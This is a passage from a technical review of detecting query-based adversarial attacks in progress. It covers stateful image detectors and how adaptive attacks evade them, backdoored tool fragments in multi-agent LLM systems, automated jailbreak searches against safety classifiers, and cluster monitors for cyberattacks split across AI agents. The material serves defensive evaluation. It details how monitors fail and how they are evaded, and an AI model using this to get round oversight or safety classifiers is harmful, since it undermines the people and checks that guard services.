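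As an illustration, allowing one false alarm per million queries makes ln γ 13.8. If attack queries shift the score by two standard deviations, each carries 2 units of information and the delay is about 7 queries. If they shift it by about a third of a standard deviation, each carries 0.05 units and the delay is about 276 queries. An attack that succeeds after 100 queries would trigger an alarm in time in the first case but not in the second.

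The delay grows with the logarithm of γ, so a stricter threshold adds relatively little delay. Reducing false alarms from one per million to one per billion raises ln γ from 13.8 to 20.7, which lengthens the delay by only half. In Veeravalli and Banerjee's simulations of a closely related rule, with a shift of one standard deviation, making a false alarm 100 times less likely lengthened the average delay from 18.6 to 27.6 observations, almost exactly as theory predicts.

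Conversely, a defender who wants an earlier alarm has to accept many more false ones. This matters most for signals that start weak and grow with the perturbation, as many stateless detectors' signals do. *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 2021) extends the theory to changes that grow or fade. The alarm then comes roughly when the information from all the queries since the change adds up to ln γ.

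If step n of an attack supplies 0.01 × n units of evidence, the total after n steps is 0.005 × n(n + 1), which reaches 13.8 at about step 53. Suppose the attack first succeeds at step 40, when the total is only 8.2. To have an alarm by then, the defender would have to accept one false alarm per 3,600 queries instead of one per million. An alarm at step 20, where the total is 2.1, would mean about one false alarm for every eight queries. The formula is less accurate at such low thresholds, but it shows how quickly false alarms increase as the threshold falls. The last 13 of the 53 steps supply 40% of the evidence, all of it after the attack has succeeded.

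### How much information real detectors provide

Published detection rates allow a rough estimate of D. Suppose the defender sees only whether a detector flagged each query. If it flags a share d of attack queries and a share f of benign ones, then

$$D = d\,\ln\frac{d}{f} + (1-d)\,\ln\frac{1-d}{1-f}$$

The table applies this to Zhou and Patel's stateless detector, using their results for ResNet-152 on ImageNet, and to Blacklight. The Blacklight row combines results from two sources. Blacklight flagged 96% of attack queries in most of its designers' tests, and it flagged 0.16% of benign ImageNet queries in tests by Park and colleagues.

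| Detector | Attack inputs flagged | Benign inputs flagged | Information per query | Queries needed for 13.8 units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhou and Patel, budget 4/255 | 4.7% | 1.4% | 0.024 | about 560 |
| Zhou and Patel, budget 8/255 | 20.5% | 1.4% | 0.38 | about 36 |
| Zhou and Patel, budget 16/255 | 91.6% | 1.4% | 3.6 | about 4 |
| Blacklight | 96% | 0.16% | 6.0 | 2 or 3 |

At a perturbation budget of 4/255, PGD typically needs only about three steps, while even the best method of adding up the stateless detector's flags would need hundreds of queries, too many for an early warning. Blacklight can give one because a near-copy of an earlier query is strong evidence from the attacker's second or third query onwards. Early warning is therefore much easier when the first few queries carry a lot of information.

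### Where the assumptions fail

The basic formula assumes that queries are independent, that the defender knows the distribution of attack scores, and that every query after the change comes from the attacker. A service under attack usually meets none of these conditions.

Successive candidates are nearly the same image, so their scores are far from independent. If a photograph has an unusually high score, its near-copies will too. In the bell-curve example, a benign photograph that scores 2 adds 2 units each time it arrives, so seven almost identical frames from a fixed camera would take the total to 14 and trigger the alarm. About one benign photograph in 44 scores at least 2, so false alarms would be far more common than one per million. The table's figure of 560 queries is also optimistic, because 560 near-copies carry much less evidence than 560 independent images. Veeravalli and Banerjee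 describe extensions of the theory to dependent observations, but these require the defender to know how the observations depend on each other.

An unfamiliar attack can lower the running total instead of raising it. A CUSUM rule designed for attack scores centred on 2 adds 2x − 2 for each query, which is negative on average whenever the real centre is below 1. A weak attack would then count as evidence of ordinary use, and only a rare run of high scores could trigger an alarm. A designer could easily cause this by estimating f₁ from finished adversarial examples, since early candidates score lower. Liang and colleagues analyse one remedy, which is to compare the data with a range of possible attacks and use whichever fits best. The designer must still specify the range, and an adaptive attacker may choose something outside it.

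Queries from other users weaken the signal further. Under the same rule, benign queries subtract 2 units from the total on average and attack queries add 2, so a single total for the whole service would drift upwards only if the attacker sent more than half of the traffic. Keeping a separate total for each account or group of similar images avoids this problem if the defender can sort the queries correctly.

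An attacker can also gradually weaken the signal during the run, for example by mixing in more and more ordinary images. Liang and colleagues show that their detection guarantees hold if the information per query falls slowly, but fail if it falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the query number. If query n carried 0.5/n units, a million queries would supply only about 7 units, half of what the threshold requires. But this attacker would have to send a rapidly growing number of useless queries.

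### False alarms on different kinds of images

The information in a near-copy depends on how often ordinary users send near-copies. Park and colleagues measured the false positive rates of Blacklight, PIHA and their own detector, GWAD, on several kinds of benign images. The rates are shares of queries:

| Benign images | Blacklight | PIHA | GWAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, shuffled | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
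| Tiny-ImageNet, shuffled | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, shuffled | 0.16% | 0.14% | 0.03% |
| Street scenes from a moving car | 2.17% | 1.43% | 0.00% |
| Night-time infrared images from aircraft | 16.92% | not applicable | 1.29% |
| Heads from films, low similarity | 2.97% | 4.55% | 0.00% |
| Heads from films, medium similarity | 0.71% | 2.25% | 0.00% |
| Heads from films, high similarity | 25.47% | 26.19% | 17.99% |

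PIHA cannot process the infrared images because they have no colour. Each of the three detectors flagged at least one in six queries from the most similar film images, which come from successive frames. GWAD flagged these about 600 times as often as ImageNet images, but it produced no false alarms on the street scenes. Similarity alone does not explain the results, since Blacklight and PIHA flagged more of the low-similarity film images than of the medium-similarity ones.

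If 25.47% of benign queries trigger a flag and Blacklight still catches 96% of attack queries, the formula for D gives 1.2 units of information per attack query, down from 6.0 on ImageNet. To keep false alarms at one per million, the defender would have to wait for about 12 queries instead of two or three, and longer if the false flags came in clusters.

The low rates in the table are less certain than they look. Each shuffled test used 10,000 images, so GWAD's 0.03% on ImageNet is three flagged queries. Neighbouring GWAD decisions share almost all of their 256-value window, so the three flags may come from a single chance event. The test contains only about 39 windows that don't overlap, which is too few to establish a rate as low as 0.03%, let alone zero.

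A defender can also adjust the threshold within one detector. When Li and colleagues lowered Blacklight's matching threshold from 25 shared hashes to 15 in tests on CIFAR-10, the false positive rate rose from 0.0% to 0.74%. Against attackers using four times the usual perturbation budget, the lower threshold raised Blacklight's detection rate for Boundary runs from 40% to 95%, but the rate for HopSkipJump runs stayed at 40%.

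Li and colleagues don't report how much sooner the alarm came, but the gain against HopSkipJump at its usual budget is probably small. By the rough estimate used earlier for CIFAR-10, the lower threshold raises the largest difference that still produces a match from about 1.7 levels to about 2.9. In the earlier example of HopSkipJump's binary search, the first match would come at the fifth halving instead of the sixth. The defender would gain one query of warning but get 7,400 more false alarms per million benign queries. The lower threshold might help more against the Boundary Attack, whose early steps are often too large to match.

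### When attacks are rare

Even a low false positive rate produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives one million benign queries and 100 attack queries in a day, and the detector flags all 100 attack queries. The next table shows the results at some of the false positive rates that Park and colleagues measured.

| Detector and benign images | False positive rate | False alarms per million benign queries | Share of alarms that are real |
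| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GWAD, ImageNet | 0.03% | 300 | 25% |
| Blacklight, ImageNet | 0.16% | 1,600 | 6% |
| GWAD, aircraft images | 1.29% | 12,900 | 0.8% |
| Blacklight, street scenes | 2.17% | 21,700 | 0.5% |
| GWAD, similar film frames | 17.99% | 179,900 | 0.06% |

The share of alarms that are real ranges from one in four in the best case to one in 1,800 in the worst. Half would be real if the false positive rate were 0.01%, a tenth of the rate that Chen, Carlini and Wagner used for their detector. At Facebook's reported volume of 300 million images a day, even GWAD's 0.03% rate would produce 90,000 false alarms daily.

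These figures count flagged queries, and one attack run can produce thousands of them. A defender who waits for many flags around the same image can be much more confident that an attack is under way than one who raises the alarm after the first few.

Waiting for one more flag is sometimes enough to make false alarms rare. If a detector flags 96% of attack queries and 0.1% of benign ones, each flag adds ln(0.96/0.001), or 6.9 units. Two flags add 13.7, almost exactly the amount needed for one false alarm per million. Waiting for the second flag would usually delay the alarm by one query and would reduce false alarms about a thousandfold if false flags are independent. False flags may be nearly independent on shuffled photographs. In film or camera footage, a frame that matches the previous one will probably be followed by another match for the same reason, so the second flag adds much less.

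### A theoretical limit for stateful detectors

A better encoding could improve the trade-off by separating attackers' near-copies from everyone else's. Hooda and colleagues tried to establish the limit of this improvement by proving upper bounds on a stateful detector's detection rate at a given false positive rate.

They begin with a simple model. The detector rounds each of an image's d values to the nearest whole number and flags a query only if all the rounded values match those of an earlier query. Benign images scatter narrowly around widely spread points, which the researchers describe as a best case for the defender. The attacker adds independent bell-curve noise with standard deviation β to every value. For each probe, the detection rate α_det then satisfies

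$$\alpha^{det} \le 1 - P\,(1 - \alpha^{fp})$$

where α_fp is the false positive rate and P is the probability that the noise moves at least one value out of its rounding bin, starting from the bin's centre. This probability is

$$P = 1 - \big(2\Phi(\tfrac{1}{2\beta}) - 1\big)^d$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. The formula in the paper contains a slip: in place of P it has the probability that every value leaves its bin. The published inequality still holds, but for images with thousands of values that probability is practically zero, so the limit is 100% and rules nothing out.

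Under the corrected version, for an image with 3,072 values and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the highest possible detection rate is 99.8% when β is 0.1, 82% when it is 0.125 and 7.3% when it is 0.15. The detection rate falls this steeply because a single changed value prevents a match. Blacklight avoids this by requiring only about half of its sampled segments to match. Accepting more false positives barely raises the limit in this model. When β is 0.15, increasing the false positive rate from 0.1% to 1% raises the limit only from 7.3% to 8.1%.

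A second theorem covers a wider class of encodings. It assumes that the distance between the encodings of two images is always at least K_L times and at most K_U times the distance between the images themselves. The detector flags a query if its encoding lies within a set distance of an earlier one. If δ is the attacker's noise and M is the average distance between two benign images, the result is equivalent to

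$$\alpha^{det} \le \Pr\left(\lVert\delta\rVert \le \frac{K_U}{K_L}\cdot\frac{M}{1-\alpha^{fp}}\right)$$

This limit barely constrains real detectors. Since K_U is at least as large as K_L, the limit falls noticeably below 100% only when the noise moves an image at least as far as the average distance between two unrelated images. Real attack queries are far closer together than that, so under the theorem a detector could still catch nearly all of these attacks with very few false alarms.

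The theorem's assumptions also exclude the detectors it is meant to explain. If K_L is above zero, two different images can never have the same encoding, but Blacklight and PIHA are designed to give near-copies the same features. Hooda and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem requires a continuous encoding and that neither detector has one, and they estimate the two constants from samples instead.

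The experiments are better evidence for the trade-off than the theorems. They measured false positives on samples of up to a million images each from ImageNet and TinyImages, a collection of 32-by-32 pictures, and detection on 100 images with added noise. For both detectors, Blacklight and PIHA, every threshold that caught more attack queries also flagged more benign ones. PIHA detected more than Blacklight on TinyImages, but both did poorly on ImageNet when the noise's standard deviation exceeded 0.01.

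The theorems and experiments concern a single probe and its original image, so they don't determine how early a detector can fire during a run of many probes. Even if a detector had only a 7% chance of catching each probe, independently of the others, its first alarm would come after about 14 probes on average. The theorem's false positive rate also applies to one pair of benign images, while a working detector compares each query with every image it has stored. If one pair in a billion matched by accident, a detector storing a million images would raise a false alarm on about one benign query in 1,000.

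### Training on unfinished runs

A detector that learns only from completed attacks may set its threshold too high for the early stages. Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested the alternative on a different kind of attack. They built systems in which a manager agent divides a task among other agents. All the agents are language models that can use tools. An attacker has tampered with some of the tools so that each adds an encrypted fragment of a malicious program to its output. After the run, a separate component collects the fragments from the agents' memory, then decrypts and executes the program, so an alarm at any point during the run leaves time to stop the attack.

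The researchers collected 2,082 runs, which averaged 14 steps. In 1,101 of them the tools added no fragments. In 553 they added fragments but the program never ran, and in 428 the attack succeeded. The detector was a standard classifier that used statistics of the text produced so far, such as how random its characters looked. The researchers trained one version on complete runs and the other on runs cut off at every possible length. The table shows the first version at three thresholds, which are the probabilities of an attack at which it raised the alarm.

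| Training data and threshold | Successful attacks detected | Median step of first alarm | False alarms, runs without fragments | False alarms, all safe runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete runs, 0.9 | 86.0% | 11 | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| Complete runs, 0.75 | 94.9% | 9 | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| Complete runs, 0.5 | 99.1% | 8 | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| Unfinished runs | 99.5% | 1 | 1.1% | 27.6% |

Training on unfinished runs moved the typical first alarm from step 8 to the first step, leaving a median of 12 steps to stop the attack. But it also raised the share of safe runs that triggered an alarm to 27.6%. Lowering the threshold of the detector trained on complete runs had a similar but smaller effect. It moved the alarm from step 11 to step 8 and quadrupled the false alarms.

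Most of these false alarms came from runs in which an attack had begun but was not completed. Fernandez Arias and colleagues label a run "safe" unless the malicious program was executed, so the safe runs include the 553 in which tampered tools had already added fragments. The two rates for unfinished runs imply that the detector flagged about 80% of those 553 runs and only about 12 of the 1,101 without fragments. Most defenders would want an alarm in the 553 runs too. An alarm at the first step can't depend on whether the attack will later fail, so counting failed attacks as safe makes early detectors look worse than they are.

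The early alarm also depended on a strong signal. Encrypted text looks nothing like ordinary tool output, and a detector that used only the current step did about as well as one that used the whole run so far. The researchers then rewrote the fragments as ordinary English words and withheld the text's length from both detectors. At a false alarm rate of about 1% on runs without fragments, the detector that used the whole run so far caught 44% of attacks, typically at step 6, and the one that used only the current step caught 30%. Using earlier steps helped when the signal was weak, but the alarm came later than it had with encrypted text.

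A threshold that works for one kind of ordinary traffic can fail on another. A version of the detector trained on tools that return weather, news and geographic data caught none of the attacks on tools that query a database. It still usually gave attacked runs higher scores than safe ones, with an AUROC of 0.864, but the threshold was wrong for the new text. Resetting the threshold on samples of the new traffic might have restored much of the lost detection. The film frames are harder for GWAD and Blacklight, because benign near-copies can resemble an attack so closely that no threshold separates them well.

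## Responding to an alarm and testing an early detector

An early alarm helps only if the defender acts on it before the attack succeeds. Hooda and colleagues write that stateful detectors commonly respond by rejecting the query or banning the account. A service can also give a less informative answer or send the case to a person for review. Each response harms a wrongly flagged user in a different way, and some reveal more to an attacker than others.

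### Four possible responses

Rejecting a flagged query denies an innocent user one answer. Li and colleagues chose rejection for Blacklight partly because this penalty is mild. The attacker loses the answer too, but learns that the query was too similar to an earlier one. OARS, the adaptive attack that QPA's designers used in their tests, depends on seeing these rejections. In *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023), Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues point out that a defender doesn't have to reveal them. But they also got past Blacklight without using rejections, so hiding them removes only one of the attacker's sources of information.

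Suspending the account is much harder on innocent users. Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed it for a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1%. If false flags are independent, a user who sends 1,000 ordinary images has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once, which would be enough for a suspension. An attacker loses the account but keeps everything learned so far. Delaying the suspension makes it harder for the attacker to tell which query caused it. Li and colleagues consider suspension a weak response because attackers often control many fake accounts.

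A less informative answer might be a label without a confidence score, or a score with noise added. In Li and colleagues' 2020 tests on CIFAR-10, the median NES run needed 1,961 queries with scores and 6,447 without them. If the service withholds scores from everyone, users who rely on them lose them too. Altered scores don't openly reveal an alarm, but attackers can adjust to them. Fu, Luo and Guo (2026) report in *Dashed Line Defense* that most defences that alter a model's outputs either need access to its parameters or fail when attackers adapt. They found that adaptive attacks could bypass even the best existing defence that doesn't need such access.

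A service could also give a flagged user a false answer. This hides the alarm better than a rejection, but an innocent user cannot tell that the answer is wrong. AdvQDet, a detector that compares images using a version of the CLIP image encoder, answers a flagged query with the stored prediction for the most similar earlier image. Ali and colleagues tested how often it confused German traffic signs of different classes. At the looser of two thresholds, 91% of the 30 km/h signs and 16% of the stop signs triggered a false alarm. At the stricter threshold, those rates fell to 32% and 0.5%, but 73% of the 80 km/h signs still triggered one. Users who sent those pictures would usually have received the label of a different sign. Li and colleagues add that misleading an attacker takes more computation and record-keeping, and that the defender must avoid giving useful answers by accident.

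Human review disrupts innocent users the least. They may never notice it, although a stranger might look at their pictures. Lee and colleagues mention forensic investigation and reports to the authorities as possible next steps. As long as the service keeps answering, the attacker gets no sign of the alarm, but the attack also continues. At the 1,800 requests a minute that Google allowed in 2019, a ten-minute review would give the attacker 18,000 more answers, and the median NES run against an ImageNet classifier needed only 11,550. Review therefore can't replace an automatic response, though it can follow one.

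### Attackers who continue after the first alarm

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight and the earlier detector of Chen, Carlini and Wagner against attackers who continue after being detected. They ran five attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier, rejected every query that the detector flagged, and let each attack continue for up to 100,000 queries. One of the attacks, ECO, is score-based but doesn't estimate gradients.

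| Attack | Queries flagged: earlier detector | Queries flagged: Blacklight | First alarm: earlier detector | First alarm: Blacklight | Attack success: earlier detector | Attack success: Blacklight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NES with scores | 1.8% | 98.4% | 52 | 2 | 97% | 0% |
| NES with labels only | 1.3% | 98.4% | 52 | 2 | 85% | 0% |
| Boundary | 1.0% | 68.8% | 54 | 28 | 82% | 0% |
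| ECO | 1.8% | 99.6% | 53 | 2 | 78% | 0% |
| HopSkipJump | 1.7% | 96.4% | 52 | 6 | 100% | 0% |

Both detectors raised the alarm early. Without a defence, the median attack needed between 760 and 6,447 queries, so even the earlier detector typically warned hundreds of queries before the attack succeeded. But its query coverage, the share of an attack's queries that it flagged, was below 2%, so rejecting flagged queries barely slows the attack if that is the only response.

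High coverage slows an attack more than random rejection at the same rate would. The median HopSkipJump run took 957 queries without a defence. If Blacklight had rejected 96.4% of queries at random, the attacker would have needed about 27,000 to get the same number of answers. For the Boundary Attack, the same calculation gives about 6,700. Both figures are far below the limit of 100,000, yet no run succeeded. This is probably because Blacklight rejects the queries an attack needs most, which are small changes to an image it has already sent.

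A detector can flag most of an attack's queries and still miss the first few, which may be all the attacker needs. When Ali and colleagues ran Square Attack against QPA on ImageNet, QPA flagged 98.1% of the queries, but 32.5% of the attacks still succeeded. Many of these attacks probably succeeded before QPA had received the 15 similar queries it needs to raise an alarm. Against AdvQDet, 4.5% of the attacks succeeded on their first query, which a detector that looks for repeated queries can't prevent.

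### A test procedure

A useful test has to show when the alarm comes and whether the response stops the attack. A tester can measure both as follows:

1. Collect benign traffic like the traffic the service receives, including video frames and near-duplicates. Set the threshold that gives an acceptable false positive rate on this traffic, and keep it for every attack.
2. Decide what counts as a successful attack, including the perturbation budget and how to measure it.
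3. Run each attack with the detector watching but not interfering. Record the first success and the first alarm, and let the run continue after the first success so that late alarms show up.
4. Work out the lead time of each run. Report the whole distribution, the number of successful attacks that never triggered an alarm and, separately, the number of attacks that never succeeded.
5. Run the attacks again with the response switched on, and record how many succeed.

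The tester needs the second set of runs because responding to an alarm changes what the attacker does next. An attack that loses half its answers will take a different path from the one the tester recorded in step 3.

The choice of benign traffic in step 1 can greatly change the result. Li, Zhang and colleagues measured false positive rates for Blacklight of at most 0.14% on ImageNet photographs and 31.68% on frames from 100 face videos. PIHA flagged 23.66% of these frames and QPA flagged 0.23%. A tester who set Blacklight's threshold on the photographs would miss that it flags nearly a third of the video frames.

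The definition in step 2 matters just as much. Ali and colleagues ran Square Attack against GWAD on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. When they allowed each pixel value to change by up to 5% of its range, 99.8% of the attacks succeeded. GWAD's designers had instead limited the Euclidean length of the change to a tenth of the image's own Euclidean length, and only 14.9% of the attacks met that limit. With a pixel limit of 1%, the two definitions gave almost the same success rate, 63.8% and 63.7%.

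### How a high detection rate can hide late alarms

The next table shows five invented attack runs, each of which continues for 1,000 queries. The last column is explained below.

| Run | First success | First alarm | Lead time | Time-to-detect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 900 | 100 | 800 | 99 |
| B | 250 | 400 | −150 | 399 |
| C | 90 | 310 | −220 | 309 |
| D | 500 | 520 | −20 | 519 |
| E | 200 | none | missed | 1,000 |

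The detector raised an alarm in four of the five runs, a detection rate of 80%. But only the alarm in run A came before the attack succeeded, so the detector gave a useful warning in 20% of runs.

The average lead time also gives the false impression that the detector usually fires in time. It is 102.5 queries across the four runs with an alarm, but it is positive only because of run A. The median of the four is −85, and if run E counts as the worst result, the median of all five is −150.

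A short positive lead time may not be enough either. Lee and colleagues argue that by the time a detector flags queries close to the decision boundary, the attacker may be near success and could finish the attack from another account or on a surrogate model. A tester could therefore also report how many alarms came early enough for the planned response to work.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) use a different measure, time-to-detect, in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. They study attackers who split a cyberattack into harmless-looking tasks and give these to AI agents through many accounts. Time-to-detect is the number of turns the attacker takes before the monitor flags a harmful one. It is zero if the monitor flags the first harmful turn, and the full length of the run if the monitor never detects the attack.

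The last column of the table shows this measure for the invented runs, counted in queries instead of turns. The average is 465. Without run E it would be 332, so a tester who left out missed attacks would make the detector look faster than it is. Scoring missed attacks at full length prevents this.

Time-to-detect doesn't account for when the attack succeeded. Run D would score 519 whether its first success came at query 500 or query 900, although the alarm would be too late in the first case and 380 queries early in the second. The penalty for a missed attack also depends on the length of the run. A missed attack of 50 queries scores 50, which looks better than run A's 99, even though run A is the only run the detector caught in time. Lead time avoids both problems, but the tester must know exactly when each attack succeeded, which is easy to establish for a misclassified image and harder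 for a cyberattack with many stages.

### Attackers who know about the detector

A detector can do well in all these tests and still fail against an attacker who knows how it works. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues argue that results from attackers who don't adapt are unreliable, because a badly tuned attack makes the defence look stronger than it is. Brown and colleagues gave six testers full access to their monitor and two months to try to get past it.

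Blacklight shows why one round of adaptive testing isn't enough. Its designers tried several attacks that altered each query to avoid a match, and Blacklight detected every one that succeeded. They counted an attack as detected after a single alarm, however, so this result doesn't show that rejecting queries would have stopped it. Similarity detectors then lost most of their protection against OARS. Three teams have since tested OARS on Blacklight and on a new detector of their own:

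| Tests by | Attack success: Blacklight | Attack success: PIHA | Attack success: the team's own detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li, Zhang and colleagues, average over all tests | 78% | 88% | 4% (QPA) |
| Park and colleagues, four attacks | 75% to 98% | 71% to 100% | 0% to 5% (GWAD) |
| Lee and colleagues, CIFAR-10, two attacks | 0% | not tested | 0% (two-phase method) |
| Lee and colleagues, ImageNet, two attacks | 35% and 55% | not tested | 0% (two-phase method) |

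The strength of the attack can greatly change a detector's test results. Park and colleagues ran one version of OARS at four settings. Its success rate against Blacklight was 0% at the weakest and 97.5% at the strongest, while GWAD stopped the attack at all four. A tester who tried only the weakest setting would have concluded that Blacklight was safe.

This may explain the odd CIFAR-10 result in the table. Lee and colleagues found that OARS never succeeded against Blacklight on that dataset, while Li, Zhang and colleagues measured success rates of 82% and 98% for the same two underlying attacks. Lee and colleagues' attacks were probably weaker. If so, the 0% success rate against their own method on CIFAR-10 is poor evidence that it resists OARS. Their ImageNet result is more informative because the same attacks did succeed against Blacklight there.

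The test of the two-phase method has two other limitations. First, it used only 20 images from each dataset. Even if an attack fails on all 20, its true success rate could be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). Second, the test covered only the first phase, the similarity filter. An attack that triggers the filter but not the correlation test would get through, so the complete system could be easier to evade than the part Lee and colleagues tested.

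The low success rates in the last column all come from the teams that designed the detectors. The evidence against Blacklight is stronger because three separate teams found that OARS could defeat it, although each team was comparing Blacklight with its own detector.

### An outside evaluation of newer detectors

In 2026, Ali and colleagues tested GWAD, QPA and AdvQDet, whose designers they describe as claiming complete robustness to OARS. Two of the published claims are slightly weaker. GWAD's designers reported a 5% success rate for one version of OARS, and QPA's designers reported up to 20% on CIFAR-10.

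GWAD failed against the ordinary Square Attack, which isn't designed to avoid detection. Against QPA, Square Attack succeeded only 1% of the time when Ali and colleagues limited the Euclidean size of the perturbation, as QPA's designers did in most of their own tests. It succeeded 32.5% of the time when they limited the largest change to any pixel value. A stronger version of the attack, with repeated attempts and a larger perturbation budget, eventually succeeded on 96% of images.

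Ali and colleagues also designed an attack to avoid detection. It succeeded against QPA on 34.5% of images at the first attempt and on 87.5% after 15 attempts with increasing budgets, by which point QPA had flagged fewer than 4% of the attack's queries. They suggest that an attacker could wait for the detector to clear its history before each new attempt. QPA resets daily, so 15 attempts would take about two weeks, far less than the 333 days its designers had estimated for an attacker who exploited the resets.

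AdvQDet did better. It flagged 99.6% of the queries from one version of OARS and none of those attacks succeeded, so an outside team has confirmed at least part of its designers' claim. Against the new attack, its protection fell as the number of attempts and the perturbation budget grew. Ali and colleagues then added random cropping, which cuts a random part out of each incoming image and enlarges it. The budgets in this table are the largest change to any pixel value, as a share of its full range:

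| Attempts per image | Perturbation budget | Attack success: AdvQDet | Attack success: AdvQDet with random cropping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 21.0% | 11.0% |
| 10 | 5% | 39.0% | 21.5% |
| 16 | 7% | 54.0% | 35.0% |
| 22 | 9% | 75.5% | 49.0% |

Repeated attempts help the attacker less than one might expect from the first row. If each attempt had an independent 21% chance of success, ten would defeat about 90% of images, rather than 39%. Some images evidently resist the attack much better than others. The budgets are also large. Even the smallest in the table is three times the common ImageNet budget of 4/255 (about 1.6% of the range), although Ali and colleagues say that people can still easily recognise the objects.

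Random cropping reduced the attack's success at every stage, by 26.5 percentage points in the last row. Attackers who adapt to cropping may undo part of this reduction. After Ali and colleagues adjusted their attack and allowed it up to 5,000 queries instead of 700, its success at the first attempt rose from 11% to 17%. The evidence for cropping also comes from its advocates, since several members of the same team had proposed random transformations as a defence in 2025.

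## Detecting a jailbreak search against a language model

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a harmful answer past a language model's safeguards. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) divide it into a payload (the harmful request) and an exploit (the added text meant to fool the model). They studied jailbreaks written by people and found that a detector that judges one prompt at a time goes out of date. As new jailbreaks appeared, the share it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months.

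Software can also search for jailbreaks by submitting a prompt, changing it and trying again, much as HopSkipJump does with images. The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* describes a search guided only by whether the system blocked each attempt. The search needed about 660,000 queries to defeat Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's system for screening harmful requests, and about 800,000 to defeat the classifier that screened inputs to OpenAI's GPT-5. The institute used accounts exempt from bans, and it expects that an ordinary account would probably have been banned after repeated flags. It recommends that developers look for suspicious patterns across many interactions.

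The defender has plenty of time to detect a search this long. An alarm after 1,000 queries would come within the first 0.2% of the run, but to raise it, the defender would have to recognize that those queries belonged to the same search.

### What changes from images

*Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways that detecting an attack in progress is harder for text than for images.

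A detector has to compare prompts by meaning, because an attacker can reword a request completely and still ask for the same thing. Similarly worded prompts can also have different meanings. For example, "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill a python?" share most of their words, but only the first is about software.

Ordinary users also send similar prompts far more often than they send near-identical photographs. A whole class may ask about the same homework, and a company's software may send one template thousands of times with different names. The detector therefore has to judge whether a group of similar prompts is harmful, and it will make mistakes. In tests by Sabolić and colleagues, a monitor that grouped similar prompts blocked 3.5% of benign traffic even when nobody was trying to provoke false alarms, compared with 0.35% for a classifier that judged each prompt alone.

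An attacker may spread the attempts over many accounts, so the detector has to compare prompts across all users. Blacklight's table of hashes makes this fast for images, but rewordings of a prompt have no exact match to look up. A text monitor therefore needs another way to avoid comparing each new prompt with every old one.

### A monitor that reviews groups of requests

Brown and colleagues group requests into clusters as they arrive. For each new request, their monitor takes these steps:

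1. A language model that sees only the current conversation gives the request a suspiciousness score between 0 and 1. This is the standard monitor, which many services could run by itself.
2. An embedding model turns the conversation into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings.
3. The system compares the embedding with the average embedding of each existing cluster. The request joins the closest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough. A cluster can contain requests from any number of accounts.
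4. The cluster stores the request with its score and discards duplicates.
5. The system decides whether the request needs a review. It does if its own score is high, or if the cluster has gathered enough evidence from other conversations. To measure that evidence, the system adds up the k highest scores in the cluster and compares the sum with a threshold. It also requires k earlier requests above a minimum score.
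6. If a review is needed, a second language model reads the new request together with the most suspicious earlier ones, and allows or refuses it. Otherwise the system allows the request.

Suppose a score of 0.7 triggers a review by itself, k is 4, the minimum score is 0.3 and the threshold for the sum is 1.6. Four accounts send related requests that score 0.35, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.45. None reaches 0.7, but they add up to 1.70, so the next request in that cluster goes to the second model.

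Unlike a CUSUM total, this sum doesn't fall when benign queries arrive. Harmless requests leave a cluster's highest scores unchanged, so an attacker can't use them to dilute the evidence. However, a large benign cluster will eventually collect a few moderately suspicious requests by chance. If 1% of benign requests score above 0.4, a cluster of 1,000 contains about ten of them, which is enough to trigger a review in this example, and the second model then has to recognise that the cluster is benign.

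The reviews are slow, but few requests need one. Brown and colleagues report almost no added delay for about 99% of traffic.

### How much earlier the monitor fires

The main tests concern harmful tasks split across accounts. Brown and colleagues cite a case in which attackers used Anthropic's Claude Code against thirty targets, dividing the work into small tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic later identified the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions.

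To reproduce this kind of attack, the researchers gave cybersecurity tasks to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model passed pieces of each task to copies of the stronger GPT-5.2, describing each piece as ordinary engineering work. gpt-oss-120b solved none of the tasks alone, but it solved 37% to 40% of them with this help. The monitor received only the attack's conversations with GPT-5.2, mixed with benign traffic from coding agents and web chats.

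The table compares the cluster monitor with the standard monitor from step 1 of the procedure. An attack counts as caught if the monitor refuses any of its harmful requests, however late.

| Benign traffic, relative to attack traffic | Monitor | Attacks caught | Benign conversations refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times | standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 times | cluster | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
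| 100 times | standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | cluster | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 times | cluster | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The cluster monitor caught more attacks at the same false positive rate, but even the lower rates affect many benign conversations. With 27,200 benign conversations and 272 attack conversations, a rate of 1.47% means a refusal in about 400 benign conversations. A large commercial service would probably have a much smaller share of attack traffic, and Brown and colleagues say that the monitor's advantage narrows as benign traffic grows very large.

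The cluster monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier. At the setting with 4.30% false positives, its time-to-detect was 25.4 harmful steps, compared with 37.2 for a standard monitor that caught 68.3% of attacks. Part of this gain probably comes from missing fewer attacks, because time-to-detect counts a missed attack at its full length. An attacker could still do considerable harm, since 25 steps may be enough to complete useful parts of a task.

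### Repeated refinement of one prompt

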